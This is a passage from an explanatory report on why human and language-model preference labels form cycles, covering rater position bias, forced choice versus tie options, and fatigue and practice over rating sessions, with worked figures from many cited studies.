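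Using a single h for everyone assumes that all raters lean the same way. In *False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators*, Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2016) give each rater a separate bias term and assume that most of these terms are zero. They prove that their method is equivalent to first removing everything a shared set of scores could explain, then looking for position bias in the remainder. The remainder contains the cyclic component and disagreements between raters about the same pair, so cycles are part of the evidence for identifying biased raters.

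Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues (2019), in *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases*, instead model a rater who sometimes compares the items properly and sometimes answers only from irrelevant features such as position. A constant bonus for position rarely changes the result when one response is much better, but a rater who ignores the content can get any comparison wrong. Suppose A is better than B, B is better than C, and a rater clicks left without reading 20% of the time and is otherwise always right. If A is shown left of B, B left of C and C left of A, 20% of the triples will be cyclic, however much the responses differ in quality. Randomizing the sides lowers this to 9%.

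Bugakova and colleagues also argue against throwing out every label from a biased rater, because someone who defaults to one side only when confused or tired still gives useful labels on clear pairs.

### Position bias in human raters

The best measurements of position bias in individual human raters come from crowdsourcing. Xu, Xiong and colleagues applied their method to four datasets, with settings meant to limit false alarms to about one in ten flagged raters. In one dataset, 94 volunteers made 14,011 judgments about which of two photographed people was older. The method flagged 17 volunteers, who had supplied about 12% of the labels. Eleven leaned left and six leaned right. One had chosen the left photograph all 63 times, and another had chosen the right one 270 times out of 360.

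The rate varied between tasks. The method flagged 6 of 346 raters who judged which of two texts was harder to read, and 36 of 340 who judged which of two universities was more attractive. In a study of image quality, it flagged 20 raters on a single reference image, all of whom favored the left. The crowdsourcing platform turned out to select the left button by default, so raters could submit an answer without choosing one. A team can fix that kind of bias by changing the interface, without a statistical correction.

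Counting how often a rater chooses the left response is not enough to identify a biased rater. Two of the raters who compared texts each chose the left text in all six comparisons. One agreed with the overall ranking on five of the six pairs and the other on only three, and the method flagged only the rater who agreed on three.

Studies of AI responses mostly report small average effects of position. In *SocialArena* (2026), which compared role-playing by language models, raters had to justify every preference. They chose the second option in 43.6% of votes and the first in 39.2%. If responses were assigned to sides at random, an h of about 0.16 would produce that imbalance among pairs like the three packing lists. With that h, even a circular layout would raise the cycle rate only from 12.7% to about 13%. *Cheems* (2025), a project on Chinese reward models, found no significant position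 preference among its human raters.

An average position bias near zero can hide strong individual biases, because the biases of raters who favor the left response and those who favor the right cancel out. Each rater's bias still affects the triples that person labels.

A lopsided average can also be misleading. In *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), human raters who had a preference chose response A over response B 58% to 64% of the time on four of the five criteria. This would indicate position bias only if the responses had been randomly assigned to A and B. Otherwise, A may have come from a better model more often. *PerSo* (2026), a study of persuasion, warns of the same problem in its human results because the correct answer came second in most of the examples people saw.

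There is little direct evidence that position bias causes cycles in human labels. Xu, Xiong and colleagues measure how the bias affects rankings, as do Bugakova and colleagues, but neither group reports cycles separately for each layout. The case for a link rests mainly on the arithmetic above and on good evidence that some raters are strongly biased.

A team that randomizes sides can look for the link between position and cycles in its existing labels. In about a quarter of its complete triples, the layout will be circular by chance, meaning that each response appears once on the left and once on the right. A rater who chooses the left response all three times in such a triple produces a cycle, as does a rater who always chooses the right. If position plays no part, these two kinds of cycle should be equally common. Cyclic preferences and careless errors can't make one kind more common than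 the other, because the direction of the circular layout was random.

With the gaps in the packing list example, 1,000 complete triples would include about 250 circular layouts. An unbiased rater would produce about 32 cycles in them, 16 by choosing the left response every time and 16 by choosing the right. A rater with an h of 1 would produce about 59, about 56 of them by choosing the left response every time. The team should run this test separately for each rater, or at least for groups of raters who favor the same side, so that opposite biases don't cancel.

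### Position bias in language-model raters

Experiments are much easier with language models, because a researcher can swap the order and ask again without the first answer affecting the second. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) tested three models on 27,734 pairs of responses, each shown in random order. GPT-5.1 chose the second response 53.1% of the time, Gemini 3 Flash 52.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 61.2%. For pairs like the three packing lists, 61.2% would correspond to an h of about 0.7, so the bias in the worked example is plausible for a model.

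The direction of the bias is hard to predict. The twelve model raters that Mikhailov and colleagues tested tended to favor the first response, though the effect varied with the language and the criterion. In *PerSo*, 12 of 15 models chose the first option between 45% and 58% of the time, while the other three preferred the second. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length favored the last answer when judging human-preference data, but resisted position bias better on factual questions. The paper's speculative explanation is that such models treat earlier text as reasoning steps and later text as the conclusion.

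A model's position bias can change from one run to the next. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalyzed 27 runs in which language models chose between two texts. The share of choices that went to the first text ranged from 11% to 92%, and in the median run position decided 40% of the items. GPT-3.5 judged one set of film summaries twice on the same day and chose the first text 11% of the time in one run and 49% in the other. An estimate of h from last month's labels may therefore be wrong for this month's, so it is safer to estimate h again for each batch.

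Position bias affects more choices when the responses are close in quality. In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested 15 models in more than 150,000 evaluations and found that the models were more consistent when one response was clearly better. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) had reported that position bias could almost disappear when the two competing models differed a lot. On one benchmark in the 2024 study, GPT-4 chose the same response 82% of the time after the two responses switched places, and Claude 3 Haiku 57% of the time. Most models gave nearly the same answers when the researchers repeated a question in the same order, so random variation can't explain most of the reversals.

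A constant bonus would also produce this pattern, so these results don't show that the bias itself grows as the gap shrinks. With h at 1, a rater's answers to the two orders will disagree 13% of the time when the gap is 3, 29% when it is 2, 50% when it is 1 and 61% when the responses are equal. Some of these disagreements are ordinary noise. Other evidence suggests that h isn't constant, however. When Yin and colleagues had models compare résumés and colors, the models tended to favor the first option if both were good and the second if both were poor. A single order term would average these two biases and could miss both. *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* (2025) covers the case where the order effect depends on the competitors' strength.

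### Non-transitivity in AlpacaEval

The most direct test of the link between position and cycles is Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*. The researchers used AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions, and had GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo compare the responses of three models at a time. They showed each pair in both orders and averaged the probabilities the rater assigned to each response. They counted an average between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie.

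GPT-4-Turbo's ratings were non-transitive on 4.0% of instructions when the three models being compared were far apart in quality, and on 8.5% when all three were close. GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings were non-transitive on 21% to 23% of instructions, regardless of the quality gaps. These figures include violations that involve ties. When the researchers removed the tie range, the rates fell below 3% for both raters.

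Strong position bias would produce the contrast seen for GPT-3.5-Turbo. The model changed at least one of its three verdicts after a swap on more than 96% of instructions. Averaging two opposite verdicts gives a result near 50%, which counts as a tie, and ties easily produce violations. The 21% to 23% figure therefore results mostly from how the researchers combined the two orders, and it does not measure the share of instructions on which GPT-3.5-Turbo has cyclic preferences.

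For GPT-4-Turbo, showing both orders instead of assigning sides at random reduced non-transitivity by 17% to 44%, depending on the models compared. The reduction was smallest when all three models were close in quality. This is the best available estimate of how much a better layout can reduce non-transitivity, although it measures the improvement over random assignment, not the total effect of position. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, showing both orders slightly increased non-transitivity, presumably because it created so many ties.

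The procedure also affected the results for whole models. When Xu, Ruis and colleagues compared 20 models on all the instructions in both orders, no three models formed a cycle. With sides assigned at random and only one answer per pair, Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B. Over 50 repetitions, the average departure from transitivity was about a third larger than in the original results. Some of that increase may be noise, because the original results averaged four answers per pair.

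Position bias and non-transitivity also occurred together on individual instructions. When GPT-4-Turbo judged three closely matched models, its results were non-transitive on 68 instructions, and on 67 of these at least one verdict changed when the order of the responses was swapped. Part of this association would exist even if position caused none of the cycles, because close calls are more likely to change after a swap and also more likely to end in ties or cycles for other reasons.

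Another result from the same experiment suggests that position bias is not the only cause of non-transitivity. When the researchers asked GPT-4-Turbo to reason step by step before answering, the number of instructions on which all three verdicts stayed the same after the responses were swapped rose from 217 to 301. Non-transitivity should then have fallen if position bias were the only cause, but the number of non-transitive instructions rose from 68 to 153. Ties don't explain the increase, since the number of non-transitive instructions also doubled, from 23 to 47, when the tie range was removed. Xu, Ruis and colleagues suggest that reasoning brings out the model's own criteria, which may be cyclic when responses are close in quality. But on nearly all of the additional non-transitive instructions, some verdict still depended on the order, so the experiment gives little evidence of cyclic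 preferences that are independent of position.

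## Forcing a choice between responses that seem equal

Many labeling interfaces make raters pick one of two responses, with no option to call them equal. The usual argument for this format, called forced choice, is that raters who cannot avoid a decision will look harder for a difference. Sometimes there is hardly any difference to find. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) gives an example from a public Anthropic dataset, in which a user asks for help with an outdoor running routine. One response asks what kind of running interests the user, and the other asks what kind of program they want. The rater had to pick one and picked the first. Across ten reward models trained on the dataset, the average gap between the two responses' scores was 0.003.

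### How forced answers produce cycles

Suppose a rater finds responses A, B and C equally good and flips a coin for each pair. The three answers will form a cycle 25% of the time. Suppose instead that the rater can't tell A from B, or B from C, but does see that A is better than C. The answers form a cycle only if the coin flips favor B over A and C over B, so the probability is again 25%. If A and B are equal and both clearly beat C, the rater flips a coin only between A and B, and no cycle is possible.

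A person can prefer A to C while having no preference between A and B or between B and C. Duncan Luce illustrated this in 1956 with a row of cups of coffee, each containing a hundredth of a sugar cube more than the one before. Nobody can taste the difference between neighboring cups, but after 400 steps the coffee has four more cubes of sugar, and most people have a preference between the first cup and the last. Luce called this structure a semiorder. Every item has a score, and a person prefers one item to another only if its score is higher by more than some threshold. Preference is then transitive, because two differences above the threshold add up to another one above it, but indifference is not, because two differences below the threshold can also add up to one above it.

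Semiorders help to interpret violations when raters do have a tie option, a button for calling two responses equal. Besides the two strict cycles, 12 patterns that involve ties violate transitivity. Six of them consist of two ties and one preference, which a perfectly consistent rater with a threshold can produce. In the other six, the rater prefers A to B and B to C but calls A and C equal, which no fixed threshold can explain. A single "violation rate" counts all 14 patterns together, including the six that a threshold can explain.

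Raters may also settle ties by a rule instead of a coin flip, such as always choosing the longer response. If all three responses seem equal, the answers follow length and never form a cycle. But a cycle can form if, as before, A is noticeably better than C and B is indistinguishable from both. If C is the longest and A the shortest, the rater will choose B over A, C over B and A over C every time. Amos Tversky designed his 1969 gambles to provoke cycles of this kind. When length is unrelated to quality, one in six such triples of responses will have the lengths in the right order for a cycle. These cycles recur whenever the rater sees the same pairs, so they look like stable cyclic preferences, but a tie option would remove them.

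### Forced choice and ties in crowdsourcing

The most informative comparison of the two formats is Hui and Berberich's *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing* (2017), which tested them on search results. The study used twelve queries from TREC, a series of search evaluations in which experts had already graded web pages for relevance. For each query, the researchers selected twelve pages, four from each of three grades, and formed all 66 pairs. Crowdsourcing workers judged every pair under forced choice and also with the option of calling the two pages equivalent. Each pair received at least three judgments in each format. The researchers combined these by majority vote and used the workers' accuracy on test questions to break deadlocks.

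Under forced choice, 96% of triples were transitive, compared with 75% when ties were allowed. Hui and Berberich conclude that forced choices are transitive, but that choices with a tie option are not transitive in general.

However, the totals measure different things. With the tie option, 98% of triples without a tie were transitive, as were 90% of those with one tie and 32% of those with two or more. A triple with exactly two ties fails transitivity by definition, so the 32% is the share in which all three pairs tied. Summed over the twelve queries, the paper's results show that few of the failures were cycles. The last column of the table, which Hui and Berberich do not calculate, gives the number of cycles to expect if the same workers had flipped coins for the ties.

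| Ties in the triple | Triples | Not transitive | Strict cycles | Expected cycles if coin flips settled the ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 566 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| One | 1,296 | 127 | 0 | 64 |
| Two | 530 | 530 | 0 | 133 |
| Three | 248 | 0 | 0 | 62 |
| All triples | 2,640 | 668 | 11 | about 270 |

With the tie option, workers produced 11 strict cycles in 2,640 triples, or 0.4%. Under forced choice they produced 97, or 3.7%. The tie format had the worse transitivity score despite producing about a ninth as many cycles. Nearly four fifths of its transitivity failures were triples with exactly two ties. Workers would produce such triples if they chose a tie whenever two responses differed by less than some threshold.

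If annotators forced to choose between "equal" responses had flipped a coin, 10% of all triples should have been cyclic, including about 7% from triples with two or more ties. The actual rate was 3.7%, which suggests that these forced answers are not pure coin flips.

The workers' agreement with the TREC experts supports this. On pairs that the experts had graded differently, forced choices matched the experts 81% of the time. When workers could declare a tie, they matched the experts on 62% of these pairs, contradicted them on 7% and called the rest equal. If workers would have kept their stated preferences under forced choice, their forced answers to the remaining pairs must have been right about 63% of the time, which is better than chance but well short of reliable.

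If workers were 63% accurate on every tie, the predicted cycle rate would fall from 10% to about 7%. A shared tie-breaking rule unrelated to relevance, such as choosing the longer page, would lower it to about 6%. Workers may have done some of both. They may also have noticed differences in relevance that three grades were too coarse to record. The comparison is rough because a majority verdict of "equivalent" doesn't mean every worker saw the pages as equal. Different workers usually judged the three pairs in a triple, so the study measures the consistency of pooled verdicts, not of individual raters.

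Hui and Berberich also conclude that the tie option lowers quality, but this depends on how one scores the pairs that the experts graded equally. A forced choice can never match an expert tie. When forced choices on those pairs counted as wrong, the two formats agreed with the experts about equally often, 59% under forced choice and 61% with the tie option. Hui and Berberich then counted forced choice as correct on half of the expert ties, which raised its agreement to 74%. This adjustment is fair if the aim is to rank the pages, but they made no similar adjustment for the tie option. A team that wants to know which pages are equally good would not adjust the scores this way.

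Their most useful finding for interface designers is that workers had no common idea of a tie. Agreement among workers with the tie option was 0.25, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Merging "equivalent" with either of the two preferences hardly changed this. But when the researchers merged the two preferences, leaving only "equivalent" and "different", agreement fell to 0.07. The workers agreed somewhat about which page was better, but hardly at all about how much better it had to be to count as different.

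### An "equally important" button

In another comparison of the two formats, the tie option seemed to make almost no difference. Tyumeneva and Vergeles asked students which of two motives for studying, such as interest in the subject or the need for a diploma, mattered more to them. Each student's answers yielded 27 triples. The 250 students who were forced to choose violated transitivity in 5% of triples on average. Another 94 students, who could also answer "Equally important", averaged 4%.

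These rates have different chance levels. Random answers would violate transitivity in 25% of triples under forced choice and in 52% when "equal" is a third, equally likely answer. Relative to chance, the second group did much better than the first. The 52% is too high a baseline for these students, though, because they seldom chose "equal". About half never used it, and the others used it for an average of six of the 27 pairs. A random rater who called 10% of pairs equal would violate transitivity in about 33% of triples, still well above 25%.

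Tyumeneva and Vergeles expected the extra "equal" button to remove violations caused by motives of similar strength. The violation rate barely fell, so they suggest that the difficulty moved from choosing between "more" and "less" to choosing between "more" and "equal". Among students with at least one violation, the rate of "equal" answers and the rate of violations had a correlation of 0.74.

Some of that correlation follows from how a violation is defined. Most violating patterns contain a tie, so a student who never uses the button has few ways to violate transitivity. A student with several motives of similar strength would often use the button and often violate transitivity, even with a perfectly steady threshold. The correlation is therefore weak evidence that these students were confused. The 4% combines strict cycles with violations that involve ties, so the result does not show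 whether the button reduced cycles here, as it did in the search experiment.

The wording probably mattered too. The instructions told students to choose "equal" only if they "REALLY" could not decide, whereas Hui and Berberich offered "equivalent" as one of three answers, and workers chose it in 39% of judgments. The tasks differ too much to attribute the whole contrast to wording, but discouraging ties is closer to forcing a choice than offering them neutrally.

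### Ties from language-model raters

Ties from language models often come from the way researchers combine answers. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) first recorded a tie whenever the model's verdict changed with the order of the two responses, and found that most violations of transitivity involved ties. With Llama-3.1-70B as the rater, 15.2% of sets of five responses contained at least one violation. They then added up the probabilities that the model gave to a win, a loss and a tie across both orders and took the most probable outcome as the verdict, which reduced the share to 4.4%.

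The reduction does not mean that the model became less cyclic, because fewer ties leave fewer opportunities for violations that involve ties. Even what Wang and colleagues call circular violations include triples in which A beats B, B beats C, and A ties with C. But the model's probabilities did contain information that the original ties discarded. Agreement with the reference verdicts rose from 80.4% to 81.6%, and from 72% to 79% for a much smaller Llama model. Part of that gain is automatic, because any tie counted as an error when the reference named a winner.

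Xu, Ruis and colleagues also let GPT-4-Turbo declare ties after reasoning step by step. The effect on non-transitivity depended on whether they were already counting averaged probabilities close to 50% as ties. The number of non-transitive instructions, out of 805, rose from 47 to 92 without that rule and fell slightly, from 153 to 144, with it.

A low cycle rate doesn't necessarily mean that a rater is good, because a weak rater with a consistent bias can look more transitive than a good one who hesitates over close pairs. In Xu, Ruis and colleagues' results, GPT-3.5-Turbo had such a strong position bias that it could barely tell the responses apart, yet without the tie range only 0.25% to 2% of its results were non-transitive. They suggest that once averaging had removed most of the position bias, other fixed biases, such as a preference for longer answers, decided the outcome.

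### Models with a tie threshold

The standard statistical models of ties extend the Bradley–Terry model. Rao and Kupper's version, from 1967, is a semiorder with noise. It adds a threshold t that one response has to overcome before the rater declares it better:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b − t))

P(B over A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b − a − t))

The remaining probability goes to a tie. If t is 0, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model, which has no ties. If t is 1.1, two equally good responses tie half the time. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, trace the threshold to Rao and Kupper's idea that a judge may be unable to perceive a small difference.

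In the model, two common treatments of ties distort the scores. The table uses t = 1.1. Its last two columns give the gap an analyst would infer from the log-odds of a win if the analyst deletes the ties or if raters settle them by coin flips.

| True gap | Better response wins | Tie | Worse response wins | Apparent gap, ties deleted | Apparent gap, coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.5% | 41.5% | 10.9% | 1.47 | 0.77 |
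| 2 | 71.1% | 24.6% | 4.3% | 2.80 | 1.61 |

Deleting ties exaggerates the gaps, whereas settling them by coin flip shrinks the gaps. Liu, Ge and Zhu prove that if forced answers to ties are random, the shrinkage always occurs under this model, though it can't exceed about 0.5 at this threshold. Datasets of human labels with ties were scarce, so they could not test the assumption on them and used language models to label the ties instead. The search experiment suggests that human answers are not quite random. If so, the true shrinkage would be smaller.

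Counting each tie as half a win for both sides has the same average effect as coin flips, without the extra noise. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes this as Chatbot Arena's method. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) tested the method by simulating 10,000 experiments in which observers declared no preference when the difference fell below a variable threshold. Splitting ties this way narrowed the confidence intervals but underestimated the real differences.

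Coin flips also raise the cycle rate, and the usual check won't detect the increase. For three packing lists that score 2, 1 and 0, forced choice with this threshold makes about 16% of triples cyclic, compared with 12.7% for a rater who follows the Bradley–Terry model. But the fitted gaps shrink to about 0.8, and the chance baseline calculated from them is also 16%, so the team will see no excess of cycles, just as with randomized position bias. To find out how many cycles forced choice is producing, the team has to collect some labels with a tie option.

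Davidson's model, from 1970, starts from a different requirement. It makes the probabilities of A winning, B winning and a tie proportional to

e^a, e^b and v × e^((a + b)/2),

where v sets how common ties are. The odds of A winning rather than B are e^(a − b) whatever the value of v, so deleting the ties leaves the gaps unchanged. Under Rao and Kupper's model they do change, because, as *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) explains, the threshold also affects the odds between the two kinds of win. In the example above, the apparent gaps after deleting ties are 1.47 between neighbors and 2.80 between the best and worst responses. The log-odds around the loop then sum to 1.47 + 1.47 − 2.80 = 0.14. Deleting ties has created a small cyclic component, though one far too small to make the majorities cycle.

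In both models, ties become rarer as the gap between two scores grows, and it takes many labels to tell which model fits better. Either is safer than deleting ties without checking. But both treat every tie as evidence that the two scores are close, and raters don't always mean that.

### What raters mean by a tie

Votes in chatbot arenas seem at first to contradict the idea that ties indicate closeness. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied three collections of votes in which 30% to 40% were draws. The gap between two models' ratings hardly predicted draws. The query was a better predictor. In a sample of 3,000 votes labeled by GPT-4.1, draws were 37% more likely on the easiest queries and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. Four rating systems also predicted outcomes better, usually by 1% to 3%, when they ignored draws instead of moving the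 two models' ratings closer together after a draw.

Forcing a choice between equally good responses is a bigger problem for leaderboards than for scores of single responses. A strong model and a weak one can both name the capital of France correctly, so their answers should be labeled a tie even though one model is much better overall. If such ties are the usual cause of cycles under forced choice, the cycles should be most common on easy, factual prompts, where many answers are equally good. A team can check this in its existing labels.

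A tie can also mean that both responses are bad. Chatbot Arena has separate buttons for "tie" and "both are bad". Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, tracked 1.26 million votes on pairs of models that did not change. The share of "both are bad" votes, which averaged 17%, rose by 1.7 percentage points a month, while the share of ties stayed level. If one button had covered both options, the apparent tie threshold would have drifted even though voters were no more likely to find two responses equally good.

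Forced choice also makes an even split ambiguous, because it can mean that every rater found two responses equal or that half of them strongly preferred each one. A "no preference" option lets researchers tell these cases apart, which is why *Perceptual Differences and Preferences in Speech Enhancement* (2026) included one in a listening test, although the ISO standard for such tests requires a choice. A cycle among the majorities is probably noise if raters are indifferent, but it may be a genuine Condorcet paradox if they strongly disagree.

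The usual practice in training is to discard pairs of similar quality, as the developers of Llama 3 did, but some recent work keeps them and labels them as ties. Chen, Yang and colleagues tested this in translation and summarization, using direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. Presenting near-equal pairs as wins made the results worse. Labeling the same pairs as ties, with either Rao and Kupper's model or Davidson's, avoided this decline. Automatic scores, not human raters, had identified the ties. *Reward Lightning* (2026) applies a threshold model to human preferences between generated videos, because an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model often gave tied videos clearly different scores. Its threshold implies that two equally good videos tie two thirds of the time.

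### When to offer a tie option and how to define it

A tie option is worth offering whenever many pairs are likely to be close, such as when one model wrote all the responses or the prompts are easy. It matters less if the team deliberately pairs strong responses with weak ones. Raters may also find a tie option easier to work with. *Subjective Image Quality Assessment with Boosted Triplet Comparisons* (2021) included a "not sure" button because earlier image studies had found that such a button reduced stress and fatigue. In the search experiment, the extra option had no significant effect on how long workers took.

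The main argument against a tie option is that raters will use it to avoid work, and the search experiment gives this some support. Workers called 31% of pairs equal even though the experts had graded them differently, and their forced answers to such pairs would probably have been right more often than wrong. The team can keep that information by first letting raters choose A, B or "equal", then asking those who choose "equal" which response they would pick if they had to. Liu, Ge and Zhu describe this sequence as a theoretical device, but it would work as an interface. The team can treat the second answer as weak evidence and exclude it when counting cycles. A graded scale of preference strength also separates weak preferences from strong ones.

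"Equal" needs a definition that raters can apply consistently. "Choose 'equal' if you would not mind which of these the user received" is more specific than "equivalent", and a few worked examples of pairs that do and don't qualify would help more than a longer definition. Raters also need separate buttons for pairs that are equally bad and pairs they lack the knowledge to judge, since being unsure which of two pieces of code is better may not be evidence that they are equally good.

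The team can then measure each rater's threshold by including pairs that experts consider equally good, such as two careful paraphrases of the same answer. If a rater calls a share s of these pairs equal, Rao and Kupper's model gives

t = ln[(1 + s) / (1 − s)].

A rater who marks half of the pairs as equal has a threshold of 1.1, and one who marks 80% as equal has a threshold of 2.2. Such a difference is a reason to discuss examples with both raters or to fit separate thresholds. Pooling their labels as if "equal" meant the same to both would produce violations that would not appear in either rater's labels alone. The button's wording should also stay the same throughout a project, because changing it shifts every rater's threshold.

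A team that already uses forced choice can measure its effect by having the same raters judge the same complete triples in both formats, with enough time in between to forget their answers. The comparison should count only strict cycles. At the rates in the search experiment, 1,000 triples would contain about 37 cycles under forced choice and about 4 with a tie option. If forced choice causes the cycles, most of the 37 should be in triples where the rater calls at least two of the pairs equal when ties are allowed.

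## Fatigue and practice over a rating session

How well a rater can tell two responses apart depends partly on when in the session they appear. Two hours in, a rater may miss a factual error they would have caught in the first ten minutes, but early on they may still be working out what the guidelines mean by "helpful". Fatigue should make labels less consistent over a session, and practice should make them more consistent. Researchers have found both effects.

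### How a tired rater produces cycles

The simplest model of fatigue keeps the rater's preferences fixed but increases random error, which affects choices in the same way as shrinking the gaps between responses. If fatigue halves the gaps between neighboring packing lists from 1 to 0.5, the share of cyclic triples rises from 12.7% to 20.8%. Practice would reduce the error and lower the share.

A tired rater may take a shortcut. Always clicking the left response can produce no cycles or only cycles, depending on which response is on the left in each pair. A rater who always chooses the longer response never produces cycles, because responses can be ranked by length. A rater who stops reading halfway through the session and goes by length will therefore have fewer cycles in the second half, as if practice had helped.

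A rater who changes method during a session can also create cycles that neither method would produce alone. Suppose a careful rater prefers A to B and B to C early on. By the time A and C come up, the rater is tired and picks C because it is longer, so the three labels form a cycle. The table gives the cycle rate for the packing lists if the rater tires halfway through the session and length is unrelated to quality.

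| When the rater judges the three pairs | Fatigue halves the gaps | Fatigue makes the rater go by length |
|---|---|---|
| All in the first half | 12.7% | 12.7% |
| All in the second half | 20.8% | 0% |
| Scattered at random over the session | 17.3% | 15.7% |

If fatigue only adds noise, scattering the pairs hardly changes the rate, which is 17.3%, close to the average of the first two rows. If tired raters take a shortcut, scattering the pairs raises the rate from an average of 6.4% to 15.7%.

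Noise that grows over a rating session raises both the cycle rate and the chance baseline, as randomized position bias does, so the team has to compare early labels with late ones to detect the growth.

### The Peterson and Brown experiment

The most detailed evidence of practice comes from an experiment in *Economic valuation by the method of paired comparison* (Peterson and Brown, 1998). *Preference Uncertainty, Preference Refinement and Paired Comparison Choice Experiments* (Kingsley, 2006) describes and reanalyzes it. At Colorado State University, 327 students chose between paired options drawn from ten goods and eleven sums of money, from $1 to $700. Four of the goods were private, such as a restaurant meal or a $500 airline certificate, and six were public, such as a wildlife refuge or more parking on campus. Students picked the option they would rather have at no cost to themselves.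 Each made 155 choices in random order, 45 between two goods and 110 between a good and a sum of money.

To find the choices that didn't fit, the researchers ranked each student's options by how often the student had chosen them, then flagged every choice in which the lower-ranked option had won. In the earlier example of four packing lists, where the rater's only slip is choosing D over A, this method flags only that choice, because A and B still have more wins than C and D.

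A flag is only a guess about which choice in a cycle was the mistake. In simulations with 21 options and normally distributed errors, about 72% of the flagged choices went against the simulated person's preferences.

The method flagged 3,688 of the 50,685 choices, or about 7%, and flags became rarer as the session went on. For two options whose win counts differ by five, Kingsley's estimates imply that the probability of a flag fell from about 7% at the start to about 4% at the end. The pairs appeared in random order, so the decline cannot be explained by later pairs being easier. Kingsley also estimated the noise in the choices directly. At the first choice, it was 1.9 times its eventual level for public goods and 2.5 times for private goods. Practice thus roughly doubled the effective gaps, the reverse of the fatigue in the packing list example. But the formula forces nearly all of this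 improvement into the first ten choices, so it is a poor guide to how long practice kept helping.

After a student's 155th choice, the computer immediately repeated all of the flagged choices and ten unflagged ones, without telling the student. Students reversed 2,256 of the 3,688 flagged choices (61%) but only 290 of the 3,270 unflagged ones (9%). Peterson and Brown concluded that the data support transitivity, and the retest favors that conclusion, because stable cyclic preferences would have led students to make most of the flagged choices again. The 39% of flagged choices that students did not reverse are weak evidence of cyclic preferences, because more than a quarter of flags would be false even if everyone's preferences were transitive.

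The evidence that practice helped is the falling rate of flags during the first 155 choices. Brown, Kingsley and colleagues (2008), in *Reliability of individual valuations of public and private goods*, found the same trend in a large set of such choices, and people also answered faster as they went along. The retest does not show that practice helped, because flags mark likely mistakes, and a student whose choices stayed equally noisy would also correct many of those mistakes the second time.

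Faster and more consistent answers could mean that people have learned what they want, or that they have found a simpler way to answer. Li, Krefeld-Schwalb and colleagues (2022), in *The More You Ask, the Less You Get*, tracked mouse and eye movements while people answered series of similar questions, such as whether they would rather have a small amount of money soon or a larger amount later. People increasingly relied on methods suited to the task. Their measured preferences best predicted behavior outside the task after as few as seven questions, and further questions made the predictions worse. A rater of chat responses might similarly learn to check the formatting first and seldom look further. That rater's cycle rate would fall while the labels became less useful for training.

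### Evidence of fatigue

Savage and Waldman (2008), in *Learning and fatigue during choice experiments*, asked people, some by mail and others online, to choose repeatedly between high-speed internet services. The mail respondents answered consistently throughout, but the quality of the online respondents' answers declined. Using a computer is unlikely to explain the difference by itself, because Peterson and Brown's students also used computers. People answering by mail can put the questionnaire aside and come back to it, which may have helped. The two samples may also have differed in other ways.

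Averages over a whole sample can hide both effects. Campbell, Boeri and colleagues (2015), in *Learning, fatigue and preference formation in discrete choice experiments*, studied repeated choices about protecting rare fish in an Irish lake catchment. They estimated that about two thirds of respondents were stable throughout. Most of the others showed signs of learning early and fatigue late, which could partly cancel out when the first choices are compared with the last.

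*Not Bored Yet* (2012) argues that researchers have exaggerated the problem of fatigue. It found no clear increase in error over the series of choices in any survey it examined, and it notes that the 1994 paper usually cited on fatigue relied on a single dataset. But its abstract treats twenty choices per person as a long survey, and a rater may judge several times that many pairs in a day. Fatigue is a greater concern in longer tasks. *Exhaustive or Exhausting?* randomized the order of questions in interviews that lasted two to three hours, and found that an extra hour made people 10% to 64% more likely to skip a question.

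Direct evidence on AI preference labels is thin. In *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation*, Du (2025) had three groups of five professional raters judge pairs of responses, each group using a different rating format. Quality fell by 0.08 per hour in the group making binary choices and by 0.06 in the group using a five-point scale. Du does not define the quality measure and did not count cycles. With five people in each group, one or two who tired quickly could account for the difference between the formats.

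Studies of other labeling tasks show what to look for in preference data. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) followed three students who labeled the sentiment of about 3,500 tweets in Setswana over some ten weeks. Agreement, on a scale where 100 is perfect, fell from 92 in the first batch to 60 in the seventh. Two of the students also gave the same label in longer and longer runs, which the researchers interpreted as labeling with little thought. But agreement was also much lower when the students had labeled a tweet more than a day apart, and the later batches coincided with deadlines and exams, so fatigue is only one possible cause of the decline.

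Individual raters can change more abruptly. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) plots the accuracy of people who sorted small images into ten categories. One was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then deteriorated sharply. Another improved at first, stayed nearly perfect for most of the session, then declined and partly recovered. The researchers picked these people because their accuracy changed, so they aren't typical. But an average over all the raters would have hidden these changes.

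### Why chat responses may be more tiring

Peterson and Brown's students compared short phrases, and each of the ten goods came up 20 times, so they could become familiar with the options. A rater of chat responses usually sees new text in each pair and can become familiar only with the task. Chat responses also take longer to read. Du's raters averaged 45 seconds per binary choice, and at that pace 155 pairs would take nearly two hours.

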